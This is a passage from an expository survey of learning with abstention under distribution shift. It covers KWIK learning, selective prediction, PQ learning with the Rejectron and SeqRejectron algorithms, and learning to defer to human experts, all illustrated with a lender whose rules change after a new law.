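All these bounds assume that H contains the true rule. When it doesn't, Li and colleagues still require the limit on abstentions to hold, although the learner's answers may be wrong. A cautious learner would do better to stay accurate and abstain more often. Li and colleagues left open how to adapt to cases where the true rule is outside H.

*Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) allows every rule in the class to be somewhat inaccurate. This approach still supports efficient reinforcement learning, but learning can be much slower, even on simple problems. The learner also needs to know in advance how far the best rule may be from the truth, and its answers may be off by about twice that distance, according to *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues,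 2021).

For yes/no answers, Zhang and Chaudhuri assume that the truth differs from some rule in H on at most l inputs. If the learner may make fewer than l mistakes, the environment can force it to abstain without limit, even when H contains a single rule. Each time the learner answers by the rule, the environment makes that input an exception. When the learner has used up its mistakes, some exceptions are still unused, so any new input might be one and the learner has to abstain. If the learner may make at least l mistakes, the total number of mistakes and abstentions has a finite limit again. With 10,000 rules and one exception, that limit is about 815 if the learner may make two mistakes and about 234 if it may make three.

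A handful of exceptions is a poor model of a new law. Every affected application after the law takes effect is an exception to the old rule, so the number of exceptions, l, keeps growing for as long as the learner runs and will eventually exceed any fixed allowance of mistakes.

### Three rules and a new law

A small example shows what happens to a KWIK learner when the rule changes. The lender's learner uses enumeration with three candidate rules:

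- A: grant if the applicant has a steady job.
- B: grant if the repayments are affordable.
- C: grant if both are true.

Rule A is correct at first. After the third application, the law changes and C becomes correct.

| Application | Steady job | Affordable | Learner's output | Correct answer | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | grant | grant | A, B, C |
| 2 | no | yes | "I don't know" | refuse | A, C |
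| 3 | yes | no | "I don't know" | grant | A |
| 4 | yes | yes | grant | grant | A |
| 5 | yes | no | grant | refuse | A |
| 6 | yes | no | grant | refuse | A |

With only one rule left, the learner has no conflicting predictions, so it never abstains again. Under the protocol it therefore receives no more labels, and it will wrongly grant a loan to every later applicant like numbers 5 and 6. It has used the |H| − 1 = 2 abstentions that the theory predicts. The new rule was in H from the start, but the learner deleted it because of a label that was correct at the time. After application 3, the learner had established that if one of these three rules holds throughout, it must be A. KWIK learning offers only this conditional kind of certainty, and the new law makes the condition false.

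The result depends on when the law changed. If it had changed one application earlier, the label for application 3 would have been "refuse", and the learner would have ended up with C by luck.

Li and colleagues note that if enumeration ever runs out of rules, the truth must lie outside H. In the example, enumeration never runs out, so the learner never gets this warning. It observes a label only when the remaining rules disagree, and with just two possible answers, at least one of those rules always matches the label, however the law changes. With three or more possible answers, a label could eliminate every remaining rule, but still only when those rules disagree.

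The coin learner has the same weakness. A robot that has estimated its grip's success rate at 95 per cent from 738 attempts will still report that figure after the true rate falls to 80. In practice this is easy to fix, because the robot still observes whether each grip succeeds and its designers only have to let it keep counting. The lender does not receive labels automatically in this way.

### Restarts and forced queries

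One repair is to restart the learner on a schedule, with all three rules restored, which requires no evidence of a change. Suppose the law changes once every 100,000 applications on average and each change affects one application in ten. With a restart every 2,000 applications, the learner abstains at most 100 times between changes. After each change, it waits an average of 1,000 applications for the next restart and makes about 100 errors. With a restart every 400 applications, it abstains up to 500 times between changes and makes about 20 errors after each one.

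This is practical because H is tiny. But with the 10,000 income thresholds, a single restart could lead to up to 9,999 abstentions, so a learner that restarts every 2,000 applications might never finish learning. A good restart interval also depends on how often the rules change, which the lender can only guess.

The other repair is to make the learner sometimes abstain at random, even when it has an answer. Gangrade and colleagues study such an algorithm in a setting where, as in KWIK learning, the learner sees labels only after it abstains. With probability p, the learner abstains, observes the label and deletes every rule that the label contradicts. Otherwise it uses the answer from some remaining rule that has one. Rules may abstain on some inputs, and the class of rules always includes one that abstains on every input.

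Suppose the learner has already eliminated B and C when the law changes, and p is 5 per cent. It will make 19 errors on average before a forced abstention falls on an affected application. (The arithmetic is nearly the same as for the lawyer's random checks, but here the learner withholds the decision it asks about.) The label "refuse" contradicts A, so the learner deletes A. That leaves only the rule that always abstains, so the learner stops answering permanently.

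Gangrade and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner with N rules makes at most (9N/p) ln(2N/δ) mistakes. The proof lets an adversary choose every label in response to what has happened so far, so the guarantee still holds after a rule change. But the bound is loose. With four rules, including one that always abstains, and p and δ both at 5 per cent, it allows about 3,650 mistakes.

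Their second guarantee is less helpful after a change. It says that over T cases, the learner abstains at most roughly pT more times than the best rule in the class that makes no mistakes over the whole run. In the example, A is wrong after the change, B is wrong on application 2, and C is wrong on application 3. Only the rule that always abstains makes no mistakes, so the learner meets the guarantee even if it never grants another loan.

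The lender can do better by combining the two repairs, so that the learner restarts only when a forced query contradicts the last real rule. The learner then restores all three rules and applies the new label to them, which eliminates A. One more abstention is enough to separate C from B. If the new law matches none of the three rules, contradictions will keep triggering restarts, and the lender's staff will be able to tell that the class itself is out of date. With noisy labels, a single clerical error would also trigger a restart, so the learner would have to wait for several contradictions before restarting and would make more errors in the meantime.

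Forced queries also add abstentions even in years when nothing changes. Querying less often reduces abstentions but means more errors before the learner notices a change. Gangrade and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable in their setting. If mistakes grow in proportion to T^μ, extra abstentions must grow roughly as T^(1−μ) or faster.

### When only answers bring feedback

The three-rule learner fails because it receives a label only when it declines to answer. In the settings studied by Sayedi and colleagues and by Zhang and Chaudhuri, the learner sees the label after every case, whether or not it answered. While the rule stays fixed, the extra labels make no difference to enumeration, because a KWIK learner answers only when the label could teach it nothing. After a change, the learner would see its error on application 5 at once.

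Some learners receive a label only when they answer, as in a 2018 study by Cortes and others that Gangrade and colleagues contrast with their own work. This fits a system that leaves a case undecided when it abstains. Li and colleagues mention a variant called "apple tasting", in which only one of the two answers brings feedback, just as one learns whether an apple is good only by biting it. A lender that learns from repayments is in this position, because it never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid.

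| When the learner observes the label | What happens after the law changes |
|---|---|
| Only after "I don't know" | It errs on every affected application and observes none of the errors |
| After every case | It errs once, and no rule is left |
| Only after an answer | It errs once, but learns nothing more if it then abstains |
| Only after "grant" | It errs once, because the error is a "grant"; it would never observe a wrong "refuse" |

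If a learner gets feedback only when it answers, and it abstains after its error on application 5, it can't find out that C is the new rule, or that a court has struck down the law and A is correct again. Forced queries would then have to be forced answers, given in randomly chosen cases where the learner would rather abstain. With a forced abstention, the lender pays for an hour of a lawyer's time, but a forced answer may put an applicant into debt that she cannot repay.

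## What can selective prediction guarantee when deployment differs from training?

A KWIK learner answers only when its data leave no doubt, so it may abstain on thousands of applications. Most practical systems use a looser standard called selective prediction, in which the classifier answers when it is confident enough and abstains otherwise. The guarantees depend on where the confidence comes from and whether the learner can see the new cases before deciding which to answer.

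### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs c. If the most likely class is correct with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average and abstaining costs c. The learner should therefore answer when p is at least 1 − c. This is Chow's rule. If a withheld loan decision costs a tenth as much as a wrong one, the lender's classifier should answer when p is at least 90 per cent. With only two classes, p never falls below 50 per cent, so abstaining never pays if c is above 0.5. (How to choose c is a matter for the later section on costs.)

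The rule uses the true probability, but the lender has only the classifier's score. The two agree if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that among cases scored at 90 per cent, 90 per cent of the answers are right. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, prove that under this condition no trigger with the same coverage has a lower selective risk than a threshold on the top score. They add that modern neural networks tend to be poorly calibrated.

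A well-calibrated classifier can lose its calibration when its inputs shift. The table below gives invented figures for 1,000 old files that the lender kept out of training and 1,000 applications made after its contract with the online shop. Half of the later applications come from the shop's young customers.

| Classifier's confidence | Old files | Errors | New applications | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
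| 99% | 600 | 6 | 300 | 3 |
| 95% | 200 | 10 | 500 | 85 |
| 80% | 100 | 20 | 150 | 40 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 50 | 20 |

On the old files, the scores are accurate. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the classifier answers 800 cases and gets 16 wrong, a selective risk of 2 per cent. Its total loss is 36 (16 for errors and 20 for abstentions), compared with 76 if it answered every case.

On the new applications, the classifier again answers 800 cases but gets 88 wrong, a selective risk of 11 per cent. Coverage is unchanged, so a lender that monitors only how often the classifier abstains would not notice the problem. Cases scored at 95 per cent now have an error rate of 17 per cent, and the lender would do better to have the classifier abstain on them. The lender would need correct answers for some of the new applications to find this out.

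Now suppose the inputs stay the same but the law changes. The classifier is now wrong about 100 applicants with steady jobs and unaffordable repayments, all of whom it used to get right. This brings its errors to 116 of 800 answers, or 14.5 per cent. All 100 applicants are among the 600 files with 99 per cent confidence, so raising the threshold to 99 per cent removes less confident answers but keeps these errors. The error rate rises to 17.7 per cent, or 106 of 600 answers.

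### Tuning on old data

Real data show the same weakness. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven public engineering datasets. Each method predicts a number, such as the strength of concrete, and gives an interval that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. The study tuned every method on the old conditions only, as an engineer must before deployment.

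Several of the methods use conformal prediction, which measures a model's errors on held-out cases and makes the intervals wide enough to cover 95 per cent of those errors. When the test cases came from the same conditions as the training data, these intervals contained the true value at least 94.6 per cent of the time on every dataset. The hardest tests used conditions outside the training data, such as concrete older than any tested specimen or a new type of engine fault. On these tests, intervals from the 11 methods that always give one contained the true value 40 to 75 per cent of the time on average, depending on the method. Tuning did not help either, and a method's gains on the old conditions were almost uncorrelated (0.04) with its gains on the hardest tests.

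The twelfth method gives more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new ones, and abstains when too few do. On the hardest tests it abstained on 85 per cent of cases on average. Its answers were mostly reliable, but on the concrete data it answered only a few cases, and its intervals contained the true value in 67 per cent of those. Lawal and colleagues regard such abstention as a legitimate safety response, but note that the method cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

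### PQ learning

In the lender's example, the threshold fails because the lender set it without looking at the new applications. The lender has those applications, even if it doesn't yet know the right decisions on them. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for using such unlabelled cases, with a guarantee that holds for any input shift.

They call the framework PQ learning, after the distribution P of the training inputs and the distribution Q of the inputs in deployment. The learner receives n labelled cases from P and n unlabelled cases from Q. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it. Two quantities must be small:

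- the rejection rate on P, which is the probability that a case like those in training falls outside S;
- the error rate on Q, which is the probability that a deployment case falls inside S and h gets it wrong.

A PQ learner trains on labeled examples from a distribution P and may abstain on test examples from another distribution Q. Its abstention rate on P plus its rate of misclassifying examples from Q without abstaining must be at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold for any P and Q, as long as the true rule belongs to a known class and is the same for both.

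The definition limits rejections on P, even though the learner will be working on Q, because no learner could limit them on Q. Q may consist entirely of cases unlike anything in training, and the learner should reject those. The limit on P prevents a learner from satisfying the definition by rejecting everything. It also indirectly limits rejections on Q, since the rejection rate on Q is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between the two distributions.

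The error rate on Q counts errors as a share of all deployment cases, while selective risk counts them as a share of only the cases the learner answers. If a lender has 1,000 new applications and a guaranteed error rate of at most 2 per cent, it can expect at most about 20 errors. But if the learner answers only 40 of the applications, half of those answers could still be wrong.

Seeing the new inputs makes a large difference even for simple rules. Suppose the lender must refuse loans whose amount falls in one unknown range, and every training file is a "grant". The range could lie in any gap between the amounts in the training files. Without the new applications, a learner would have to withhold its decision on every amount it hasn't seen. With them, it can withhold decisions only in gaps that contain more than, say, five new applications, and answer "grant" everywhere else. The forbidden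 range fits inside a single gap, so this learner makes at most five errors on the batch.

However, the learner needs a batch of cases, which the lender could collect by deciding its applications once a week. Where answers can't wait, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the check afterwards, for instance once a day, and flagging answers that the learner should have withheld.

### How Rejectron decides what to reject

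Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for rival rules that explain the training data equally well.

1. It trains a classifier h that makes no errors on the training data.
2. It searches the class for a rule that agrees with h on every training case and disagrees with h on as many of the accepted new cases as possible.
3. If even this rule disagrees on no more than a share ε of the new cases, it stops.
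4. Otherwise it rejects every input on which the two rules disagree, and goes back to step 2.

Each round rejects more than a share ε of the new cases, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The search in step 2 runs the ordinary training procedure on an artificial dataset, which contains many copies of each training case and one copy of each accepted new case, labeled with the opposite of h's answer. The many copies force the new rule to fit the training data, and the reversed labels encourage it to disagree with h on the accepted new cases.

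Suppose the correct rule is to refuse any loan whose repayments exceed some share of income. The training files contain grants up to 30 per cent and refusals from 40 per cent, with none in between, and h sets the limit at 35. The lender sets ε at 5 per cent and has 100 new applications, of which eight have a share between 30 and 35 per cent and 12 have one between 35 and 40. In the first round, the strongest rival puts the limit at 40 and disagrees with h on 12 applications, so Rejectron abstains on the range from 35 to 40. In the second round, a rival with a limit of 30 disagrees on eight, so Rejectron also abstains on the range from 30 to 35. No rival disagrees on the other 80 applications, and h decides those. If only three applications had fallen between 30 and 35 per cent, the algorithm would have stopped after the first round, and h could have got all three wrong.

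Errors stay rare because the true rule fits the training data, which makes it one of the possible rivals. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted new cases, the true rule would disagree with h wherever h was wrong, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Rejections stay rare because Rejectron never rejects a training case. A region that contains none of the n training cases is unlikely to contain many future cases from the same distribution, provided the class of rules is not too rich.

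Richness here means the VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible combination. For a single limit on repayments, d is 1. The theorem then gives these figures, with δ at 5 per cent:

| Training cases and new cases, each | Limit on rejections of training-like cases | Limit on errors on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.4% | 18.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1% | 2.2% |

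The limits shrink roughly with √(d/n), so a hundred times as much data reduces them by a factor of less than ten. Without a shift, the corresponding limit shrinks faster, with d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no PQ learner can do better than √(d/n), so for those classes a guarantee against every possible Q requires the slower rate.

The same kind of guarantee holds if an adversary with full knowledge of h picks the new cases. In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers on eight lowercase letters and then built a test set in which half the images were ordinary letters. The other half were near-copies of one misclassified image per letter, each with a single pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain from training data alone, rejected 24 per cent of this test set, barely more than the 21 per cent of ordinary letters it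 rejected, and it erred on the near-copies. Any method that decides what to reject before seeing the test inputs has this weakness, because an adversary can find one accepted error and repeat it. A simple relative of Rejectron, which trains a second model to tell the test images from the training images, made few errors on the images it accepted and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet did well when the unfamiliar half consisted of capital letters, so seeing the test inputs before deciding what to reject matters most when someone has chosen those inputs to do harm.

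### What a shift adds to the cost

PQ learning limits errors and rejections separately, without weighing one against the other. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) returns to Chow's approach, which assigns a loss of 1 to an error and c to an abstention. As in PQ learning, the learner has labelled training cases and unlabelled new ones. It considers every rule that fits the training data, calculates the loss from each possible set of abstentions if that rule were the true one, and chooses the set with the smallest worst-case loss. It can also abstain on a case with some probability between 0 and 1.

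The average cost per case is then at most

c × TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n,

where TV is the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. The second term is the usual limit for learning without a shift, so the first is all that the shift adds.

Suppose the lender's rules weigh nine features in a linear formula, which gives d = 10, and it has 100,000 training files and as many new applications. Each abstention counts as a loss of 0.1. The shop's customers make up 30 per cent of the new applications, no one like them appears in the training files, and the other applicants are as before. The distance is 0.3, so the bound is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.0036 = 0.0336. That is a loss of about 34 per 1,000 applications, compared with 100 if the learner always abstained. A learner that answered everything might get all 300 of the shop's customers wrong.

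The lender could get the same result by abstaining on exactly the shop's customers, if it knew who they were. The learner doesn't know which cases are unfamiliar, and in general the region they occupy may be too complicated to learn. But abstaining on exactly that region is one of the options the learner compares, so the option it chooses has a worst case at least as good.

The distance can exaggerate the problem. Suppose the training files did include such customers, and their share has risen from 30 to 60 per cent. The distance is again 0.3, but no type of applicant is more than twice as common as before, so the error rate can at most double. A refined bound that accounts for this gives 0.0073 instead of 0.0336. The rise in loss comes mainly from cases that were rare or absent in training.

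Kalai and Kanade show that their guarantee implies one much like PQ learning's, and that the reverse is not true. Their guarantee also avoids the slow √(d/n) rate, though only for the average loss over many repetitions. They also argue against abstaining whenever the training data leave the answer open, as enumeration does in KWIK learning. For some classes, the learner would then abstain on nearly every new case, even when nothing had shifted.

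### Doing it in reasonable time

Both algorithms rely on a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any dataset, including artificial ones with contradictory labels. For many classes of rules, no fast procedure is known. In practice, people would use an ordinary neural network instead, and the proof would no longer apply.

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) explain in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* that PQ learning is probably intractable if P can be any distribution, even for rules that only require several conditions to hold at once. Fast algorithms therefore assume that the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian or one in which every combination of yes/no features is equally likely.

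The method first trains a classifier on the old data. It then takes the cases that the classifier labels "grant" and looks for a polynomial of the features whose average is much larger on the new inputs than on the old ones. It rejects the new inputs on which this polynomial is largest. It does the same for the cases labelled "refuse" and repeats until no such polynomial remains. Each round removes a much larger share of the new cases than of the old ones, so the method rarely rejects cases from the old distribution, P.

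The gain in speed is large, but so far it is more theoretical than practical. For rules of the form "refuse if A and B hold, or if C, D and E hold, and so on", with s such clauses over d yes/no features, the running time of the best earlier method grew roughly as d to the power √s. The new method needs only d to a power of order (log s)². For rules that test whether a quadratic formula exceeds zero, the running time improves from exponential to polynomial in d. These results describe growth for large problems and leave out constants, so the new exponent may not be smaller for a rule with a hundred clauses. A lender's files are also far from uniformly distributed.

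### Adversarial cases in a stream

A learner that must answer each case as it arrives cannot inspect a batch first. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) studies a stream without most of the batch setting's protections. An adversary fixes the true rule and a distribution of ordinary cases, both unknown to the learner. In each of T rounds, the learner receives either a fresh ordinary case or one the adversary has inserted. It answers or abstains, then observes the correct label.

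The learner is penalized for every wrong answer and for every abstention on an ordinary case, but not for abstaining on an inserted case. Without this exemption, the task would be hopeless for many simple classes, since an adversary could keep choosing inputs on which the remaining candidate rules disagree. Because of the exemption, the adversary can be allowed to insert any number of cases.

An algorithm from 2023 solved the problem for learners that know the distribution of ordinary cases in advance. Yu and Blanchard's algorithm, AbstainBoost, doesn't need that knowledge. It combines many weak learners, which use earlier cases to estimate how much the remaining candidate rules still disagree on ordinary inputs. If the adversary fixes its insertions beforehand, then over T rounds errors grow at most as T^(3α) and wrongful abstentions at most as T^(1−α), apart from logarithmic factors and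 the VC dimension. The designer can choose α between 0 and 1/3. At α = 1/4, both grow at most as T^(3/4), so their share of all rounds goes to zero as T grows.

The limit on abstentions can be uninformative until the stream is very long. When the number of cases, T, is a million, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, but the logarithmic factor multiplies this by about 80, so the limit exceeds the number of cases. Even for the simplest classes and with the hidden constant set to 1, the limit falls below T only after about half a billion cases.

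Yu and Blanchard also prove that some trade-off is unavoidable. For one very simple class and any learner, some adversary can force, on average, at least T^α/32 errors or at least T^(1−α)/2 wrongful abstentions in T rounds. With a million rounds and α = 1/2, that means at least about 31 errors or at least 500 wrongful abstentions.

When an adversary reacts to the learner's answers, the guarantees cover only classes with some extra structure, such as linear rules, and the general case is open. A variant of the algorithm gives nearly the same guarantees when the learner observes the label only after it answers.

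### When the rule itself changes

Most of these results assume that one labelling rule holds throughout. Goldwasser and colleagues state this assumption and give changed laws as a case where it fails. In the streaming setting, the same rule also labels every case, including those the adversary inserts.

Suppose the new law lowers the repayment limit to 25 per cent of income. Every applicant between 25 and 30 per cent should now be refused. The training files in that range are all labelled "grant", so every rule that fits them also predicts "grant" there. Rejectron finds no rival rule that disagrees, so it makes predictions for these applications instead of abstaining, and gets them all wrong. The proof fails because it assumes the true rule is one of the possible rivals, but the new rule contradicts the training data and the search excludes it.

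Kalai and Kanade's bound fails in a similar way. Suppose the applicants are the same as before, but the law has reversed one decision in ten. The distance between the distributions is zero, so for the lender with nine features the formula gives a loss of 0.0036, while the actual loss is about 0.1. The bound misses the change because, as noted earlier, inputs alone cannot reveal a changed label. PQ learners have no more information than a drift monitor, although they make better use of the new inputs.

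Chandrasekaran and colleagues do allow the training and deployment labels to disagree, and their error limit rises with the disagreement. If the inputs are again the same and the law reverses one decision in ten, the limit is 10 per cent plus ε. A learner could get every affected application wrong and still stay within this limit, so the result guarantees only that the error rate will not be much higher than the share of decisions the law has reversed.

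In the stream, the learner observes labels, so it could restart when a label contradicts every candidate rule, as the KWIK learner with forced queries did. The theorems don't cover such a restart, however.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

An agent that takes a sequence of actions can face changed dynamics, and a guarantee still holds under one kind of rule change. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task by copying an expert's demonstrations.

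The agent has m recordings of the expert in the old environment, which include every state and action, and n recordings of the same expert in the new environment, which include only the states. For example, a company might have complete steering data from its own test cars but only dashcam footage from the city where it wants to drive next. The dynamics may differ between the environments in any way, but the possible states and actions, the costs and the expert's policy stay the same.

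The agent has to learn a policy and a rule for when to stop. The researchers ask for two properties:

- Completeness: in the old environment, the agent stops early in at most a share ε of runs.
- Soundness: in the new environment, the cost that the agent runs up before it stops exceeds the expert's cost under the same stopping rule by at most ε on average.

The SeqRejectron algorithm first collects all the candidate policies that match every recorded action and picks one as the base policy. It then uses the recordings from the new environment to choose a small group of the other matching policies as validators. In deployment, the agent follows the base policy, but before each action it checks what the validators would do and stops if any of them would act differently.

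A failure occurs if the base policy departs from the expert's behavior before any validator disagrees with it. To see why a small group of validators can prevent this, suppose someone draws 20 policies at random, with repeats allowed, from the candidates that fit the data, then draws a 21st in the same way to represent the expert. On any given recording, each of the 21 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the base policy, so the chance that the 21st does so strictly before all the others is at most 1 in 21. A result from game theory turns this into a way of choosing validators that works for every expert among the candidates, not only for a randomly drawn one. Drawing several such groups and combining them makes a failure unlikely.

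Completeness also requires the group of validators to be small. Each validator matches the old recordings, so it seldom disagrees with the base policy on a fresh run in the old environment, but every additional validator adds a chance of a needless stop.

### Why longer tasks need not require more data

The obvious alternative is to run Rejectron separately at each step. Errors add up across steps, so in a task with H steps, each step gets only 1/H of the total error allowance. The amount of data Rejectron needs grows with the inverse square of the allowance, so the total grows with H². A task with 200 steps would need 40,000 times as many recordings as a task with one.

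SeqRejectron treats a whole run as a single trial, in which the validators either stop the agent in time or don't. The length of the run affects neither the argument about the 21 policies nor the number of validators. The number of recordings needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, divided by ε².

With 10,000 candidates, 100,000 recordings of each kind and a 5 per cent risk of failure, one setting of the theorem limits early stops in the old environment to 2.6 per cent and excess loss in the new one to 19 per cent of the largest possible loss in a run. Both limits are the same whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

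The length of a run, H, can still affect the guarantee in two other ways. If every step can add to the cost, the largest possible cost of a run grows with H, and so does 19 per cent of that maximum. This matters less where the cost is a single event, such as a crash. If the policy uses a separate rule for each step instead of one rule for all steps, the number of candidate policies multiplies with every step, so its logarithm grows in proportion to H.

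Policies that choose their actions partly at random are harder to handle, because two of them can differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. For these, Goel and colleagues add up the differences over the run and stop the agent when the sum passes a threshold. They tested this version on a simulated moon lander, using 30 recordings without wind to train it and 30 unlabelled recordings with wind. With a suitable threshold and three validators, the agent handed over control rarely in calm conditions and often in wind, which brought performance closer to the expert's. The test used a shortcut to select the validators, because no efficient method is known for policies with random choices, so it is stronger evidence for the general idea than for the theorem.

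### What SeqRejectron needs from the expert

The guarantee covers any change in dynamics, but only because the expert's policy stays the same, so the right action in each state doesn't change. New dynamics take the agent to states that the old recordings don't cover, where the candidate policies disagree and the agent stops. But if a robot's gripper has become slippery and the expert now squeezes harder on objects that look the same as before, the expert's policy has changed. The old recordings all support the old grip, so no validator flags it and the agent doesn't stop.

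Goel and colleagues give a version of the guarantee for experts who behave differently in the two environments. Its bound on excess loss includes a term that grows with the square root of the mismatch. If even the best single policy departs from one of the experts in 4 per cent of runs, that term is about 20 per cent of the largest possible loss, ignoring constant factors.

Soundness also excludes any costs after the agent stops, so a car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway satisfies it. The analysis of agents whose policies involve chance also covers an arrangement in which the expert takes over when the agent stops and later costs are counted too.

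The hardest requirement to meet is the set of recordings from the new environment. Someone must have done the task there often enough to fill a dataset, and the designers must know that those recordings come from a different environment. A company that plans to enter a new city can arrange this in advance. If the dynamics change while the agent is already working, it can't choose its validators until an expert has worked under the new conditions long enough to produce the recordings.

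## When should the learner hand a decision to a person?

An agent that stops in time avoids its own mistakes, but the person who takes over may also be wrong. Chow's rule ignores this, because its penalty c for abstaining is the same whoever takes the case. Learning to defer instead scores the classifier and the person together, so an error counts the same whoever makes it.

### The objective and how to train for it

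Let h(x) be the classifier's answer to case x, m the person's answer and y the correct one. The rejector r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the classifier keeps it. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard objective, which is to minimise the average over all cases of

(1 − r(x)) × 1[h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × 1[m ≠ y],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, also charge for each consultation. If that charge is β, measured in errors, a case should go to the person when

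P(m ≠ y | x) + β < P(h(x) ≠ y | x).

If the left side were the same for every case, this would be Chow's rule with c equal to that sum. In practice it varies. Loan officers are better at some files than others, and β rises when many systems defer to the same few people at once. A person can also do better than the best possible classifier, because she may know things that the file doesn't contain. She can telephone the applicant, for instance, and learn that the rent is about to go up. (An agent that acts in sequence can call on a mentor in much the same way, except that some of its mistakes can't be undone.)

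Madras and others introduced the modern version of this framework in 2018. The objective changes in jumps, so the usual gradient methods can't minimise it directly. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag found a smooth substitute with the same best solution. Their network has one score for each class and one for "defer", and it converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Each training case needs the features, the correct answer and the person's answer. Training raises the share of the correct class, and if the person was right, it also raises the share of "defer".

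Suppose that for a certain kind of file, "grant" is correct with probability 0.7, "refuse" is correct with probability 0.3, and the loan officer is right with probability 0.9. With ideal training, the system gives each option a share equal to its probability divided by the sum of all three, 1.9. "Grant" gets 37 per cent, "refuse" 16 per cent and "defer" 47 per cent, so the system defers. Training accounts for the cost of consulting the officer by putting a smaller weight on the "defer" part.

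### A deferral rule that the new law has overtaken

Suppose that before the new law, the lender's classifier was wrong on 5 per cent of files in every category and its loan officers were wrong on 8 per cent. The trained rejector therefore leaves every case to the classifier. The law then changes the correct answer for some files in a category that makes up 20 per cent of applications. The classifier's error rate in that category rises to 60 per cent, while officers who have studied the new law are wrong on 25 per cent of those files. Error rates on all other files stay the same.

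If the classifier still decides every application, it errs on 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 per cent of them. If the officers decide applications in the affected category, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 per cent. The table compares these options with two cruder ones, first by errors alone and then with a tenth of an error added for each consultation.

| Who decides | Errors per 100 applications | Errors plus consultation cost |
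|---|---|---|
| Classifier decides everything | 16 | 16 |
| Officers take a random fifth | 15.1 | 17.1 |
| Officers decide everything | 11.4 | 21.4 |
| Officers take the affected fifth | 9 | 11 |

Deferral saves money here only if the lender can tell which files to defer. Sending a random fifth of the files to the officers costs more than it saves, and so does sending all of them.

The rejector will not find the right policy by itself, because it still uses the old estimates of 5 and 8 per cent. Both are out of date because the correct answer y appears on both sides of the deferral rule, so a change in P(y | x) alters the reliability of the classifier and of the person even if neither behaves differently. An officer who was right to approve applicants with steady jobs and tight budgets in October will wrongly approve the same people in December if nobody tells him about the directive.

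If the officers, like the classifier, get 60 per cent of the affected category wrong, deferring those cases leaves the overall error rate at 16 per cent and adds the cost of consulting the officers. The lender might not notice, because the officers and the classifier would agree. The problem would be even harder to notice if the lender treated the officers' decisions as the correct answers, because it would then measure their error rate as zero. So the lender has to teach the officers the new rule and test them on it, using answers from someone who knows the law, before it sends them more cases.

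### Keeping track of a person who changes

People's reliability also varies when the rules stay the same. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7 per cent in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. An ordinary deferral system uses one average for the whole day.

Their remedy is to use a recurrent network as the rejector, so that it carries a summary of earlier steps forward. With each new case, the network receives a record of whether the person was right the last time the system deferred to them. A simpler version has a separate "defer" score for each position in a session, such as the fourteenth case of the day.

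The main test used small photographs in ten categories. Few datasets record one person's answers over a long session, so the researchers simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real crowd workers. Of 2,571 workers, 18 had seen their accuracy drop by more than ten percentage points between the first and second half of their 200 images, and the researchers picked the three from this group. The figures below are the whole system's accuracy, in per cent.

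| Worker's pattern | Ordinary deferral | With memory | With memory but no feedback on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect, then a sharp decline | 90.4 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| A temporary lapse | 91.5 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| Improvement, then a gradual decline | 93.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

When the researchers replaced the simulated answers with the workers' real ones, the gains were similar (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points). With only 200 answers, the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

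The last column, which matters most for a rule change, shows that the system kept nearly all of its advantage without any information about how the person was doing. It could do this because it had learned in training when in a session each worker tends to slip. When a simulated worker's accuracy fell by 15 points for five steps, at a time the network had not been trained to expect, the gain over ordinary deferral during those steps shrank to 2.4, 0.7 and 0.2 points. Feedback contributed between 0.2 and 0.6 points in that test. A new law is a similar surprise, because the network could not have learned from earlier sessions when to expect it.

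In a test on chest X-rays, the memory raised the system's average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 when a simulated radiologist tired over a working week in a pattern from a real fatigue study. The researchers first scaled the pattern to the accuracy of real radiologists, but the variation was too small to change the deferral decisions over the week. They then amplified it until the decisions changed, which they call a stress test. The result is good evidence that the method can follow an expert whose accuracy drifts strongly, but not that real radiologists drift enough to need it.

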